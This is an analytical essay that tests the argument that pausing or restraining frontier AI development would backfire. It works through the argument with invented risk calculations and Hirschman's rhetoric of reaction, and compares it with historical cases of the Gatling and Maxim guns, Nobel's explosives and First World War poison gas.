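# Does Holding Back AI Do More Harm Than Good? The Argument Tested Against Earlier Weapons

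## What the claim says and what it has to show

In the debate over artificial intelligence, restraint means choosing not to build the most capable systems, or building them more slowly or under limits. A single company or state can hold back regardless of what others do (unilateral restraint), or several can accept the same limits together, usually with some way to check compliance (coordinated restraint). The case for either is that advanced AI could do enormous damage, up to human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to control it reliably. Many people who accept both points still oppose restraint because they think it would cause more harm than it prevents. This is the backfire argument. Inventors and governments made similar arguments about machine guns, dynamite, poison gas and nuclear weapons, long before the debate over AI.

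The chief executive of Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time), recently made this claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The same essay calls for laws that would slow down the whole industry, so Amodei rejects a pause but accepts some kinds of restraint.

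### Three arguments under one name

His sentence combines arguments that depend on different facts. The most common in the AI debate is the race-to-safety argument, which holds that careful developers must stay ahead because careless or hostile ones would otherwise lead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives the commercial version. Safety is expensive because a company has to monitor its models during training and delay whenever something looks risky, and only a company with a lead and some market power can afford this. Decker argues that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. The essayist Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, describes the national version, in which America pauses, China does not, and America ends the pause where it began, with China closer behind. Alexander also notes that the companies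 most worried about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one would slow them the most.

Restraint can also backfire even if no worse actor is involved, by prolonging a dangerous period or making it end more abruptly. The usual mechanism is compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause and unused computing power builds up, so AI jumps forward when the pause ends, leaving less time to find faults than steady progress would have. Alexander also had a longer-term worry. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a century, with engineered pathogens the most likely cause. These are one person's guesses, and they compare AI with never having AI, so they are evidence against a permanent ban but hardly against a two-year pause. Alexander concluded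 much the same, that short, well-chosen pauses could help a lot without adding much to the other dangers.

Another argument is that people will die for lack of what AI would have given them. Amodei came to AI from biology, hoping for treatments for major diseases, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to estimate how many deaths delay would cause. The bluntest version is in a pseudonymous forum post, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. "If no one builds it, everyone dies", wrote wolajacy (2026), reversing the title of a well-known book against building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The post's argument depends on the claim that a pause would break the momentum behind investment, which drives short-run progress, and bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*,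 doubts this, because if the technology is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. The disagreement matters because a permanent loss of AI would harm every later generation as well as the people who would die during a temporary delay.

The three harms shouldn't be added together, because they depend on different assumptions about whether a pause holds. If a rival builds the technology anyway, the medicines still arrive, somewhat later and from another supplier. If a pause holds so well that the medicines never come, then no rival has taken the lead. An opponent of restraint can still argue that a pause does harm either way, since one that rivals ignore helps the wrong people and one that everyone observes leaves patients to die without the medicines. I think that is the fairest way to read someone who makes both arguments at once.

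On that reading, each harm counts only in proportion to the chance of the kind of pause that would cause it.

Coordination also affects the two arguments differently. A verified agreement among all the serious developers would answer the race-to-safety argument but not the argument from withheld benefits. In 2026, Alexander argued against a strategy he calls SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", under which safety-minded companies stop and their employees quit even if competitors carry on. He still supports a global pause, according to Mowshowitz's reply to him, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments and, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Alexander therefore objects to unilateral restraint, while Amodei's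 sentence covers any pause.

### What the race-to-safety argument needs

The race-to-safety argument has five premises:

1. A rival will build the technology anyway, and soon (the rival premise).
2. The rival is more dangerous than the careful side.
3. Restraint by the careful side changes who leads.
4. The careful side will use its lead for safety.
5. The careful side's own racing adds little risk.

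An invented example shows how they work together. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer leads and 20% if a careless one does. The careful developer has an 80% chance of leading if it proceeds at full speed and a 50% chance if it holds back. Proceeding then carries a risk of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%, and restraint carries 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%, so the careful developer should proceed. But if racing makes it cut corners, so that the risk if it leads rises from 10% to 15%, proceeding carries a risk of 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 20% = 16%. That is higher than the 15% risk under restraint, so it should hold back.

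| Invented case | Chance the careful side leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if the careless side leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed, racing adds no risk | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Hold back | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Proceed, racing adds risk | 80% | 15% | 20% | 16% |

Proceeding is safer only if the risk that racing adds, multiplied by the careful side's chance of leading, is less than the rival's extra danger multiplied by the gain in that chance. Here the rival's extra danger is 10 points and the gain is 0.3, which gives 3 points. With a 0.8 chance of leading, racing can therefore add at most 3.75 points to the careful side's own risk. If the rival also hurries and both sides' risks rise equally, the limit drops to 3 points.

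Amodei concedes part of this harm when he writes that being ahead "accelerates the field". He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for recruits and customers pushes others to copy them. He denies that the strategy is a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he thinks it works better for a company at the front of the field, so the harm done by getting there remains.

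The premise about rivals has to be strong. The example assumes that somebody builds the system either way. If restraint created a one-in-five chance that nobody built it during the period in question, the risk of restraint would fall from 15% to 12%, the same as the risk of proceeding, even before counting the dangers of racing.

How much worse the rival is matters just as much, and developers are poor judges of it. If the careless side's risk were 12% instead of 20%, racing could add only 0.75 points before it stopped being worthwhile. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarizes the reasoning as "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate", and objects that people on both sides of most conflicts believe this of themselves. Buterin borrows a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing between honest debate, an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people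 who are right, and violence, which works equally well for anyone. Racing looks like violence, because two companies that each think the other careless will both do the sum above, get 12% against 15%, and race. Some rivals really are worse, but a developer's confidence that its rival is one of them is weak evidence.

Whether restraint changes who leads depends on the kind of restraint. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version, in which a company stops for good and its people leave. In Irving's version, a company halts its work on new capabilities, moves the staff to products and to alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and resumes if the others do not follow. Suppose this cuts the careful side's chance of leading only from 80% to 75%. The risk is then 12.5%, half a percentage point higher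 than if the company proceeded, and a modest chance of drawing others into a real agreement could outweigh the difference. Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes something similar for states. The United States would pause to show China that it was serious, negotiate hard for a slowdown, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China seemed determined to race anyway.

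The example's 10% assumes the remaining premise, that the careful side will use its lead for safety. A lead protects people only if the leader uses it to slow down. Alexander's 2023 survey describes a "surgical pause", in which the West would pause for just under two years if it were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind. So the race-to-safety argument is also a plan for restraint, but at a later date. The plan fails if the lead is too short. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Both are judgments, but if either is roughly right, the careful side's 10% is too low and the calculation shifts towards restraint.

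### Hirschman's three patterns

Reformers in other fields have met the backfire argument for two centuries. In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) examined the opposition to the French Revolution's declaration of rights, to the extension of the vote and to the welfare state, and identified three recurring patterns. Perversity, the backfire argument, is the claim that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters intend. Futility is the claim that it will change nothing that matters. Jeopardy is the claim that the reform, even if desirable in itself, will endanger an earlier, hard-won achievement. Hirschman later developed the lecture into a book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991).

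All three arguments appear in the AI debate. "A pause makes catastrophe more likely" is a perversity argument, "someone will build it anyway" is a futility argument, and the warning that a pause would sacrifice medical progress or the democracies' lead is close to a jeopardy argument. Critics of the AI companies use these patterns too, for example when they say that a company founded to reduce the danger has brought it closer.

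Hirschman pointed out that it is difficult to argue both that a measure will backfire (perversity) and that it will have no effect (futility), and that different critics generally make the two arguments. A measure with no effect cannot have a bad effect. In the AI debate, people often make both arguments in one sentence, saying that others will build AI anyway, so stopping would be a disaster.

That sentence is consistent if restraint could be futile in changing whether anyone builds the technology but perverse in its effect on who does. This depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one refused. The speaker has to hold that others would replace the careful developer's engineering but not its caution. If restraint changed nothing in the invented example, the careful side would keep its 80% chance of leading, and holding back would carry the same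 12% as going ahead. People who want Anthropic to quit face the reverse problem. The more its departure would slow the field, the less replaceable it is, and the more its caution may be worth too.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but doubted that they are nearly as common as people claim. Seat belts may cause some accidents by making some drivers less careful, but they are unlikely to raise the total number of deaths. Side effects usually reduce a benefit without eliminating it. In Colombia he kept hearing that a 1936 land reform had led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help. He studied the record and concluded that the law had achieved a good deal and that its critics had defamed it. In England, Parliament acted on the argument that poor relief bred poverty, and in 1834 it made the workhouse the only form of relief. The results were so harsh that they discredited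 the perversity argument for a long time.

None of this shows that the backfire argument about AI is wrong, but its familiar pattern is a reason to ask for evidence. Hirschman argues that perverse effects are rare, largely because governments make policy in small repeated steps and can correct their mistakes. That reasoning only partly applies to AI. Unlike careless drivers, who are not trying to defeat the seat belt, a rival state may be trying to exploit a pause, and nobody can rerun a race to superintelligence. A government can, however, end a pause that is going badly, provided it can still recover the ground it lost. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), which looks at more recent uses of the three patterns, similarly finds that evidence sometimes supports them but that they are often speculation without evidence.

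Hirschman also warned his own side. Writing in The American Prospect after the book came out, he listed three bad habits of reformers: claiming that disaster is imminent unless their reform passes, claiming that history is on their side, and claiming that all good things go together, so that the reform has no real downsides. He thought the first was the easiest to give up. Campaigners for AI restraint can hardly give it up, since their whole case rests on the disaster, and Hirschman was objecting to imaginary disasters. It is fairer to accuse them of denying the downsides. Grace calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating it. That may be true, but anyone who takes the argument from withheld benefits seriously will want an estimate of what would be lost. The rival premise is the AI companies' own version of the claim that history is on their side.

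### Questions for each case

Hirschman settled the Colombian dispute by checking the record, and we can do the same for the older weapons. We first need to know what people predicted. "This gun will shorten wars" and "the enemy will have this bomb within a year" are both reasons to build a weapon, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. We then need to know what evidence people had at the time, because a prediction can come true even if it was only a guess.

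Who gained from believing the prediction also matters. Decker's post against unilateral stopping opens with a notice that Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored it and that the views are independent. Amodei runs a company that sells frontier models. People tend to check convenient beliefs less carefully than inconvenient ones, though having an interest in the prediction doesn't make it false.

The next step is to establish what happened. The last and hardest is to establish what would have happened if the choice had been different, known as the counterfactual. Both those who raced and those who held back can always say that things would have gone worse otherwise, so their convictions cannot settle the question. Better evidence comes from the other side of the race: what the rival was actually building, how far it had got, whether it was reacting to the racer's programme, and how many other people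 could have done the same work.

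## The Gatling gun and dynamite, 1861–1918

Richard Gatling, an Indianapolis businessman, patented a hand-cranked gun with revolving barrels in November 1862, during the American Civil War. He later said he had wanted to save soldiers' lives. This is a humane-weapon argument, the claim that a new weapon will reduce suffering by deterring war or making it shorter, smaller or less brutal. If the claim is true of a weapon, then choosing not to build it leads to more deaths. Opponents of an AI pause say the same about delaying new medicines.

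### Gatling's argument

In a letter to a friend, Lizzie Jarvis, Gatling recalled watching troops leave for the front in 1861 and watching the wounded, sick and dead come back. Most of the dead, he wrote, had died of sickness and exposure. It occurred to him that a gun that let one man "do as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely remove the need for large armies, so that fewer men would face battle and disease. With the missing step filled in, the argument runs:

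1. Disease kills more soldiers than the enemy does, and men catch it because they are in an army.
2. A fast enough gun lets one man do the fighting of a hundred.
3. Armies with such guns need fewer men.
4. Governments will therefore raise smaller armies.
5. Fewer men will die, whether of wounds or of disease.

Gatling was right about disease, which killed roughly two of every three soldiers who died in the Civil War. He exaggerated when he said his gun would let one man do the work of a hundred. Marcot's *The Development of The Gatling Gun* gives the first model's rate of fire as 200 rounds a minute when nothing jammed, while a trained soldier with a muzzle-loading musket managed about three. One gun therefore matched some 65 muskets. An 1864 advertisement put the crew at five to eight men, so each did the work of about ten musketeers, which was still a large saving. Gatling also assumed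 that governments would reduce their armies if they needed fewer men to fight, but he gave no example of an army that had sent soldiers home.

*Maybe there's a pattern here?*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer dynomight, quotes the passage from Gatling's letter and dates it to 1861, which makes it look like a plan. Marcot dates the letter to 15 June 1877, when the design was sixteen years old and Gatling had customers in Europe and Asia. The letter is therefore his later recollection, as a gun seller, of why he went into guns.

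Documents from the 1860s support only part of this claim. Gatling told the Patent Office in 1862 that the gun needed only a few men to operate it, according to an unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, so he had the idea of saving labour from the start. In his sales literature of 1863, quoted by HistoryNet, he argued instead that no troops would stand up to the gun, because "men will not fight on such terms of inequality". The gun could end wars by frightening the enemy only while one side had it, and Gatling went on to sell it to almost anyone.

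Ten weeks after the letter to Jarvis, the Gatling Gun Company wrote a sales letter to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, which had just been through a violent strike. A 2013 Harry's Place blog post, *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street*, takes its title from that sales letter. The letter to Jarvis is poor evidence of Gatling's motives in 1861, though none of this proves he was lying. He may well have felt both compassion and a strong wish to sell guns, and he could have been sincere but wrong about what armies would do.

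### Sales, colonial wars and larger armies

The Union army barely used the gun. General Benjamin Butler bought a dozen for $12,000 and used two at Petersburg, and the navy's Mississippi Squadron ordered one. The best early evidence for the 1863 sales pitch came from New York, where three Gatlings guarded the New York Times building during the draft riots that July. The rioters, who had no Gatlings, stayed away, and the guns never fired.

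Business improved after the war. The US Army ordered 100 guns for about $178,000 in August 1866, and Japan, Switzerland and Prussia had placed orders by June 1867. Russia, Turkey, Egypt, China and many others followed. Some of the company's demonstrators used their guns against a prospective customer's enemies and drove back a charge, according to American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* (2025), a reissue of a 1950s article.

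In colonial wars, the Gatling gun did let a small force do the work of a large one. American Heritage describes one gun cutting down 473 Zulus within minutes in 1879. In 1882, 370 British troops with a few Gatlings took Alexandria and held it for four days against thousands of rioters and Egyptian soldiers. But Gatling's argument covered only the lives of the army that had the gun, and a weapon that lets a few hundred men hold a city also makes it easier to capture one. It is hard to say how many colonial campaigns would have been impractical without such guns, but the guns can hardly have reduced the number of campaigns.

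In Europe, where every power could buy the same weapons, armies grew. Germany had 422,589 soldiers in 1880, or 0.94% of its population, and 491,825 in 1887, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Strength of the German Army (1890–1914)*. Its peacetime army in 1914 was 806,000, according to a figure the British war minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1924). The two sources may count soldiers differently, but the increase of about 90% since 1880 is too large for that to explain. Germany's population grew by only about half over the same years. In 1914 Austria-Hungary had 424,303 men under arms, Italy 270,000 and Britain 183,100. During the war, Germany alone mobilised more than ten million.

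Railways did more than any weapon to make this growth possible, because they could carry and feed millions of men. The gun did not cause the growth, but it gave no government a reason to resist it. Suppose two neighbouring countries each have 10,000 soldiers, and both buy guns that do the work of 9,000. If one sends 9,000 men home and the other keeps everybody, the second has a far stronger army. Either country would be foolish to cut its army, so both end up with 10,000 men and the guns. Gatling assumed that commanders would use his gun to replace soldiers, but commanders with a rival to worry about kept their soldiers and used the gun to add firepower.

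*The New Gatling Gun*, a June 1880 article in New Zealand's *Nelson Evening Mail*, made the same mistake as Gatling. It argued that military machinery, like commercial machinery, saves labour, "and in war, labor means life". A factory owner who needs fewer workers to fill an order has good reason to employ fewer, but a general has no fixed amount of work, because the fighting he must be ready for depends on the enemy.

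Machine guns would probably have developed in much the same way if Gatling had stuck to farm machinery. A Pennsylvania regiment had taken the hand-cranked Ager "coffee-mill" gun into action in March 1862, before Gatling had his patent, though it overheated and jammed. A Confederate captain had built a repeating cannon, the French were secretly developing a 25-barrelled volley gun, and Benjamin Hotchkiss produced a revolving cannon in 1871. Gatling could have truthfully said that somebody else would soon build a machine gun. That would have been a reason to think his refusal would achieve little, but not a reason to think the gun was humane.

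### Maxim's gun and the First World War

Hiram Maxim, another American, developed the type of machine gun used in the First World War while working in England. His gun of 1884 needed no crank because it used the force of its own recoil to eject the spent cartridge, load the next and fire it. It was fed by a belt and fired about 600 rounds a minute. All the major armies in the war used guns that worked by recoil. Maxim too had hoped that such machines would make war unthinkable, according to The Diplomat's *Alfred Nobel, Technology, and the End of War*.

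Artillery killed more men in the First World War than the machine gun did, though people often credit the machine gun with most of the killing. In British official statistics on some 212,000 wounded men, shells and mortar bombs caused about 59% of wounds and bullets about 39%. The statistics don't separate machine guns from rifles, so machine guns can have caused at most two-fifths of those wounds, and probably a good deal less. American Heritage repeats a much higher estimate by George Chinn, a Marine officer who wrote a history of the machine gun for the US Navy, that the weapon caused 92% of all casualties. That is almost certainly wrong. The British sample leaves out men who died before reaching a doctor, and bullets may have killed a larger share of them, but hardly enough to raise the machine gun's total to 92%.

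Machine guns mattered more than their share of wounds suggests. They helped defeat the frontal attacks of the first months and forced both armies into trenches, where shells then hit them. Generals responded to the stalemate with more guns and more men. The machine gun, which Gatling's successors had made three times as fast as his own, had become one reason each side needed millions of soldiers.

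Deaths from disease did fall, at least relative to deaths in battle. On the Western Front disease killed fewer than a tenth as many British soldiers as combat did. This doesn't support Gatling's argument, since the armies there were among the largest in history. The proportion fell mostly because of clean water, better latrines, typhoid inoculation and antiseptic surgery, and also because shells and bullets killed so many more. In the Boer War of 1899–1902, both sides had Maxim guns, and disease still killed more British soldiers than the Boers did. The improvement was still incomplete in 1918, when influenza swept through crowded camps and troopships. Disease killed about as many American soldiers in the war as combat did.

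### Nobel's argument

Alfred Nobel, the Swedish chemist and industrialist, wanted a weapon so terrible that nobody would dare to start a war. His best-known invention, dynamite, was sold mainly to builders and miners. Nitroglycerin was a powerful explosive that killed many of the people who handled it. In 1867 Nobel found that mixing it with a chalky earth made it slightly weaker but much safer, and he sold the mixture as dynamite. Peter Nobel, a descendant of Alfred's brother, mentions the Gotthard railway tunnel and the Panama Canal among the projects it made possible in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (2001). Soldiers used some dynamite in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, but Nobel's important military product was ballistite, a nearly smokeless gunpowder for which he sought a patent in 1887. He bought the Bofors gun factory in 1894.

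Nobel did not expect dynamite to end war. When he met Bertha Kinsky in 1876, she raised its military uses, and he replied that it was too weak. As dynomight recounts, he wished he could produce something of such "frightful efficacy for wholesale destruction" that wars would become impossible. Kinsky, who soon became Bertha von Suttner, was later one of Europe's leading peace campaigners, and she and Nobel wrote to each other for the rest of his life.

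Nobel and Bertha von Suttner returned to the subject in Zurich in 1892, when she teased him about his dynamite factories. He answered that the factories might end war sooner than her congresses would, because once two army corps could destroy each other in a second, civilised nations would recoil and send their troops home. *The Woman Behind the Nobel Peace Prize*, from the Nobel Peace Center, gives a longer version and attributes it to a letter. The historian Irwin Abrams, who worked through the correspondence for *Bertha von Suttner (1843-1914) and Other Women in Pursuit of Peace*, from the United Nations Library at Geneva, places it in a conversation known only from her account, which he says historians generally accept as credible. The idea was certainly Nobel's, since he expressed it on other occasions, but the exact words may be partly hers.

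The argument works only if war would ruin both sides, and the people who decide on war know this in advance and expect the ruin to reach them. Nobel saw that the last condition was hard to meet. He told a friend that deadlier armaments alone would not bring peace because the effect of explosives was too limited. War would have to be as deadly for civilians at home as for troops at the front, and he thought bacteria might make it so.

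Nobel also had some evidence that weapons unable to destroy an army in a second did not deter war. Weapons had improved enormously during his career, yet France, Prussia, Russia and Turkey had still fought major wars. He would presumably have replied that none of those weapons was terrible enough. The First World War did not strictly test his prediction either, because no army could yet destroy another in a second. But it did show that weapons can be capable of killing millions and still not deter countries from starting a war. Nobel assumed that horror would deter, but he had no way of knowing how much horror it would take or how many people would die before weapons reached that point. Nuclear deterrence is a later form of his hope, based on a weapon that comes much closer to meeting his condition.

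Nobel also considered other routes to peace besides deterrence. In 1891 he suggested to Suttner that governments agree to put off any hostilities for a fixed period, and the next year he proposed that European states join forces against any power that attacked another. In January 1893 he told her of his plan for a peace prize, to be awarded every five years and only six times. He wrote that if thirty years were not enough to reform the system, there would be a total return to barbarism, whereas Suttner expected peace before the end of the century.

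Like Gatling, Nobel would have changed little about the weapons of 1914 by refusing to work on them. The French chemist Paul Vieille made a smokeless powder in 1884, three years before Nobel applied to patent his own, and British chemists developed cordite soon afterwards. But without dynamite, miners would have gone on using raw nitroglycerin or gunpowder until somebody else found a safer mixture.

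### What a list of disappointed inventors can prove

Dynomight's essay tells the stories of Gatling and Nobel alongside four others. Members of a German rocket society dreamed of space travel, and some later built missiles for Hitler's army. The aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont hoped that aircraft would keep European powers away from the Americas, and later begged the League of Nations to ban them as weapons. Mikhail Kalashnikov asked in old age whether he was guilty of the deaths his rifle had caused. Leo Szilárd helped start the American atomic bomb project and then petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without warning. The essay states no conclusion and never mentions AI, though one reader commented, "I feel like this is about AI."

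The stories are less alike than they seem. Gatling, Nobel and Santos-Dumont predicted that a weapon would reduce war or its costs. Szilárd feared that Germany would build the bomb first, which is the premise about rivals. Kalashnikov wanted to arm his own side after seeing three soldiers share one rifle. The rocket builders wanted to leave the Earth. Their story is relevant to whether people who refuse to build a weapon can be replaced, because their society turned down an army contract and the army hired away its best members, including the young Wernher von Braun.

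A larger problem is that such a list is compiled by looking for failures. Suppose 40 inventors over a century predicted that their weapons would reduce suffering, and 30 were right. An essayist looking for disappointed hopes would still find ten, enough for an essay. The essay could look exactly the same if 38 of the 40 had been wrong. A list of failures shows that such hopes can fail, which is useful to know when somebody presents one as obvious, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

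Regret also makes a good story, which can spread whether or not it is true. Many people have heard that Nobel founded his prizes after a newspaper mistakenly printed his obituary and called him a merchant of death. Sachs traces the story's popularity to a 1959 biography and thinks it extremely unlikely that the phrase was Nobel's deciding reason. Peter Nobel finds no evidence that a bad conscience motivated the peace prize. Gatling did sometimes express regret late in life, according to HistoryNet. In a discussion of dynomight's list, a Hacker News commenter pointed out that inventors who felt no regret, or kept it to themselves, are less likely to appear in essays.

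Successes are harder to notice than failures, because when a weapon deters an attack there is no battle to remember, and historians can dispute whether the attack was coming. One possible example, rarely told, comes from the Nobel family. During the Crimean War of 1853–56, Alfred's father, Immanuel, made underwater mines to protect Russia's ports, and he later published a book recommending them as a defence that spared men. Sir Charles Napier, a British admiral who achieved less than he had hoped in the Gulf of Finland, blamed the mines. According to Peter Nobel, he said the gulf "was full of infernal machines". Napier had reason to blame the enemy's devices for his own results, so this is not proof, but the argument that mines were a humane weapon seems to have come at least partly true.

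A fair test would choose its cases by a rule fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes, such as including every weapon that an inventor or a government publicly predicted would reduce deaths. It would score the predictions and ignore how the inventors felt about them afterwards. It would also have to set a deadline, because Gatling's forecast of smaller armies came partly true about a hundred years late. Armies in rich countries shrank in the late twentieth century, when precise long-range weapons made huge numbers of soldiers less useful.

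Until somebody does that work, the individual cases are more useful than the count, because each shows a step that can fail. In Gatling's case, the step that failed was his expectation that armies would use a gain in firepower to send men home. Supporters of the race-to-safety argument similarly expect a careful developer to use a lead to slow down. Both expectations require whoever has the advantage to give some of it up while a rival is still competing.

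## Poison gas, 1899–1945

Governments tried to ban gas shells before anybody had built one that worked. At the Hague Peace Conference, the powers that accepted the 1899 *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This coordinated restraint applied only in wars between countries that had accepted the declaration, and it lapsed if a country that had not accepted it joined either side.

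The United States refused. Richard van Pelt, who writes about the First World War for the Oregon museum Willamette Heritage, reprints the reasons given by the American naval delegate, the strategist Alfred Mahan. Mahan argued that the effects of such shells were unknown, so nobody could say whether they would be more or less merciful than the shells already in use. He added that people had once condemned firearms and torpedoes in the same terms, and that delegates who thought it lawful to sink an ironclad at midnight, drowning four or five hundred men, had no logical ground for objecting to suffocation by gas. According to an army history in the Combined Arms Research Library, Secretary of State John Hay also argued that a future weapon might prove more humane and effective than anything America had.

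Mahan and Hay claimed only that gas might be merciful. Nobody could refute that in 1899, but not knowing what a weapon will do is no more reason to expect mercy than cruelty, and armies give up least by accepting a ban before any of them has the weapon. The United States also gained nothing by staying free to develop gas. When it entered the First World War in April 1917, it had no gas weapons and had to buy masks from Britain and France. Germany had accepted the ban and still had a long lead, because it had the world's strongest chemical industry.

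### Chlorine from cylinders, 1915

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released about 160 tons of chlorine from some 6,000 steel cylinders, and the wind carried it into the French trenches. The gas killed more than 1,000 French and Algerian soldiers and injured about 4,000, according to Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*. Germany could say it had kept its promise not to use gas projectiles, because the gas came from cylinders. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, calls this argument "hair-splitting" and notes that the Hague powers had separately banned poison and poisoned weapons, with no exception for cylinders.

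German apologists also appealed to the purpose of the ban. *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915), in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, reported a semi-official Cologne Gazette article which argued that the Hague powers had wanted to prevent needless killing. The article said gas shells were inhumane because they fell without warning on men who could not escape, whereas a "stupefying" cloud merely forced soldiers out of a position, as flooding did. Within about a year Germany was firing lethal gas shells too. Artillery delivered about 85% of the toxic gas used during the war.

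The premise that a rival would otherwise go ahead did not hold when Germany used lethal gas in 1915. France had tried tear-gas grenades, but no other country was about to use a lethal gas. The British needed several cabinet meetings to approve a reply and five months to prepare one. Erich von Falkenhayn, who commanded the German army, said he used gas because ordinary weapons had failed against trenches.

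Breaking the ban at Ypres won Germany a strip of ground, about 50 guns and some 1,800 prisoners, but it had too few reserves nearby to push through the gap. Two days later a German officer, Rudolf Binding, wrote in his diary that the world "will rage about it at first and then imitate us". Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria had worried, rightly, that the wind in Flanders usually blew from the west, towards the Germans. The British went on to launch about 150 of the war's 220 cloud attacks, and the Germans 50.

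The French and British soldiers were helpless because they lacked masks. No treaty had forbidden masks, so the Hague declaration was not to blame. The French had disregarded intelligence reports about the cylinders, and the British had several days' warning but assumed the attack would fail.

### The humane case after the war

The best-written defence of gas came from J. B. S. Haldane, a Cambridge biochemist who had fought in the trenches and breathed chlorine in a sealed room to test respirators. In *Callinicus*, Haldane (1925) argued that mustard gas, an oily liquid whose vapour blisters the skin and lungs, killed one man for every forty it put out of action, while shells killed one for every three. He thought the politicians who had outlawed gas were ignorant of the facts and the soldiers were sentimental about "cruel and obsolete killing machines". He complained that the Hague rule had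 forbidden tear-gas shells, which he considered the most humane weapon ever invented, but permitted chlorine clouds, which he considered exceedingly cruel.

Haldane also predicted that gas would make wars shorter. Artillery would soak an area perhaps thirty miles long and ten deep with mustard gas. After two days, when the blisters had developed, the artillery would stop gassing the forward positions, and sealed tanks and soldiers chosen for their resistance to blistering would advance behind an ordinary barrage. An army with plenty of mustard gas could gain two or three miles a day, which would end the trench deadlock and lead to a war of movement and a fairly quick decision.

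In America, General Amos Fries, head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, made much the same case and added the premise about rivals. Fries and West (1921) wrote in *The Future of Chemical Warfare* that an American would not agree to give up a powerful weapon when he knew "that an outlaw nation would use it against him". They wanted the country to announce that it would use gas to the greatest possible extent in any future war. Neither Fries nor Haldane was neutral. Fries was defending his own service, and Haldane cheerfully admitted that biochemists like him would become important if gas war returned.

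### What the 2% counts

Fries took his main statistic from the Surgeon General's list of 258,338 American battle casualties. Gas accounted for 70,752 of them and for about 1,400 of the 46,519 deaths, so about 2% of the gas casualties died, compared with about 24% of the others. Fries mistakenly wrote that a man wounded by gas had twelve times as many chances of recovery. Such a man was about a twelfth as likely to die, but the chance of surviving was 98% for gas casualties and 76% for the others.

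Much of the gap in death rates between gas and other weapons comes from men whom shells and bullets killed outright. Among Americans who reached a hospital, a little under 2% of gas cases died, compared with about 8% of those with other wounds. Gas deaths at the front were also harder to recognise. Many were recorded simply as "killed in action", according to Geoff Bridger's *The Great War Handbook*, which Forces War Records cites. Each such mistake lowers the death rate for gas and raises the rate for everything else. But even if 1,000 of the American deaths attributed to other weapons were really caused by gas, the rates would be 3.3% for gas and 23.6% for everything else, a difference too large for bad records to explain.

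The number of casualties is doubtful as well. Doctors struggled to tell real gas cases from imagined ones, and some men faked their symptoms. Haldane describes leaflets dropped from aeroplanes that told tired soldiers how to get a safe trip to hospital by touching earth contaminated with mustard gas. Counting mild and invented cases makes gas look less deadly because it lowers the share of casualties who died.

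Masks matter far more than any of this. The Americans arrived late in the war with good respirators, when mustard gas caused most of the casualties. In May 1915, British troops at Hill 60, near Ypres, had almost no protection against chlorine. The British official history, quoted in *Chemical weapons in World War I*, records that 90 men died in the trenches or on the way to a dressing station. Another 207 reached one, where 46 died almost at once and 12 after long suffering. In total, 148 of the 297 casualties died, or about half. Counting only the 161 men who survived their first minutes at the dressing station would give 12 deaths, or 7%. Haldane knew this history and put the death rate from the early gas clouds at a quarter or more.

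| Casualties counted | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, British at Hill 60, 1915 | 297 | 148 | 50% |
| Gas, Americans, 1917–18 | 70,752 | about 1,400 | 2% |
| All other American battle casualties | 187,586 | about 45,100 | 24% |
| Gas, all armies | about 1.3 million | about 90,000 | 7% |
| Gas, all armies except Russia's | about 820,000 | about 35,000 | 4.3% |

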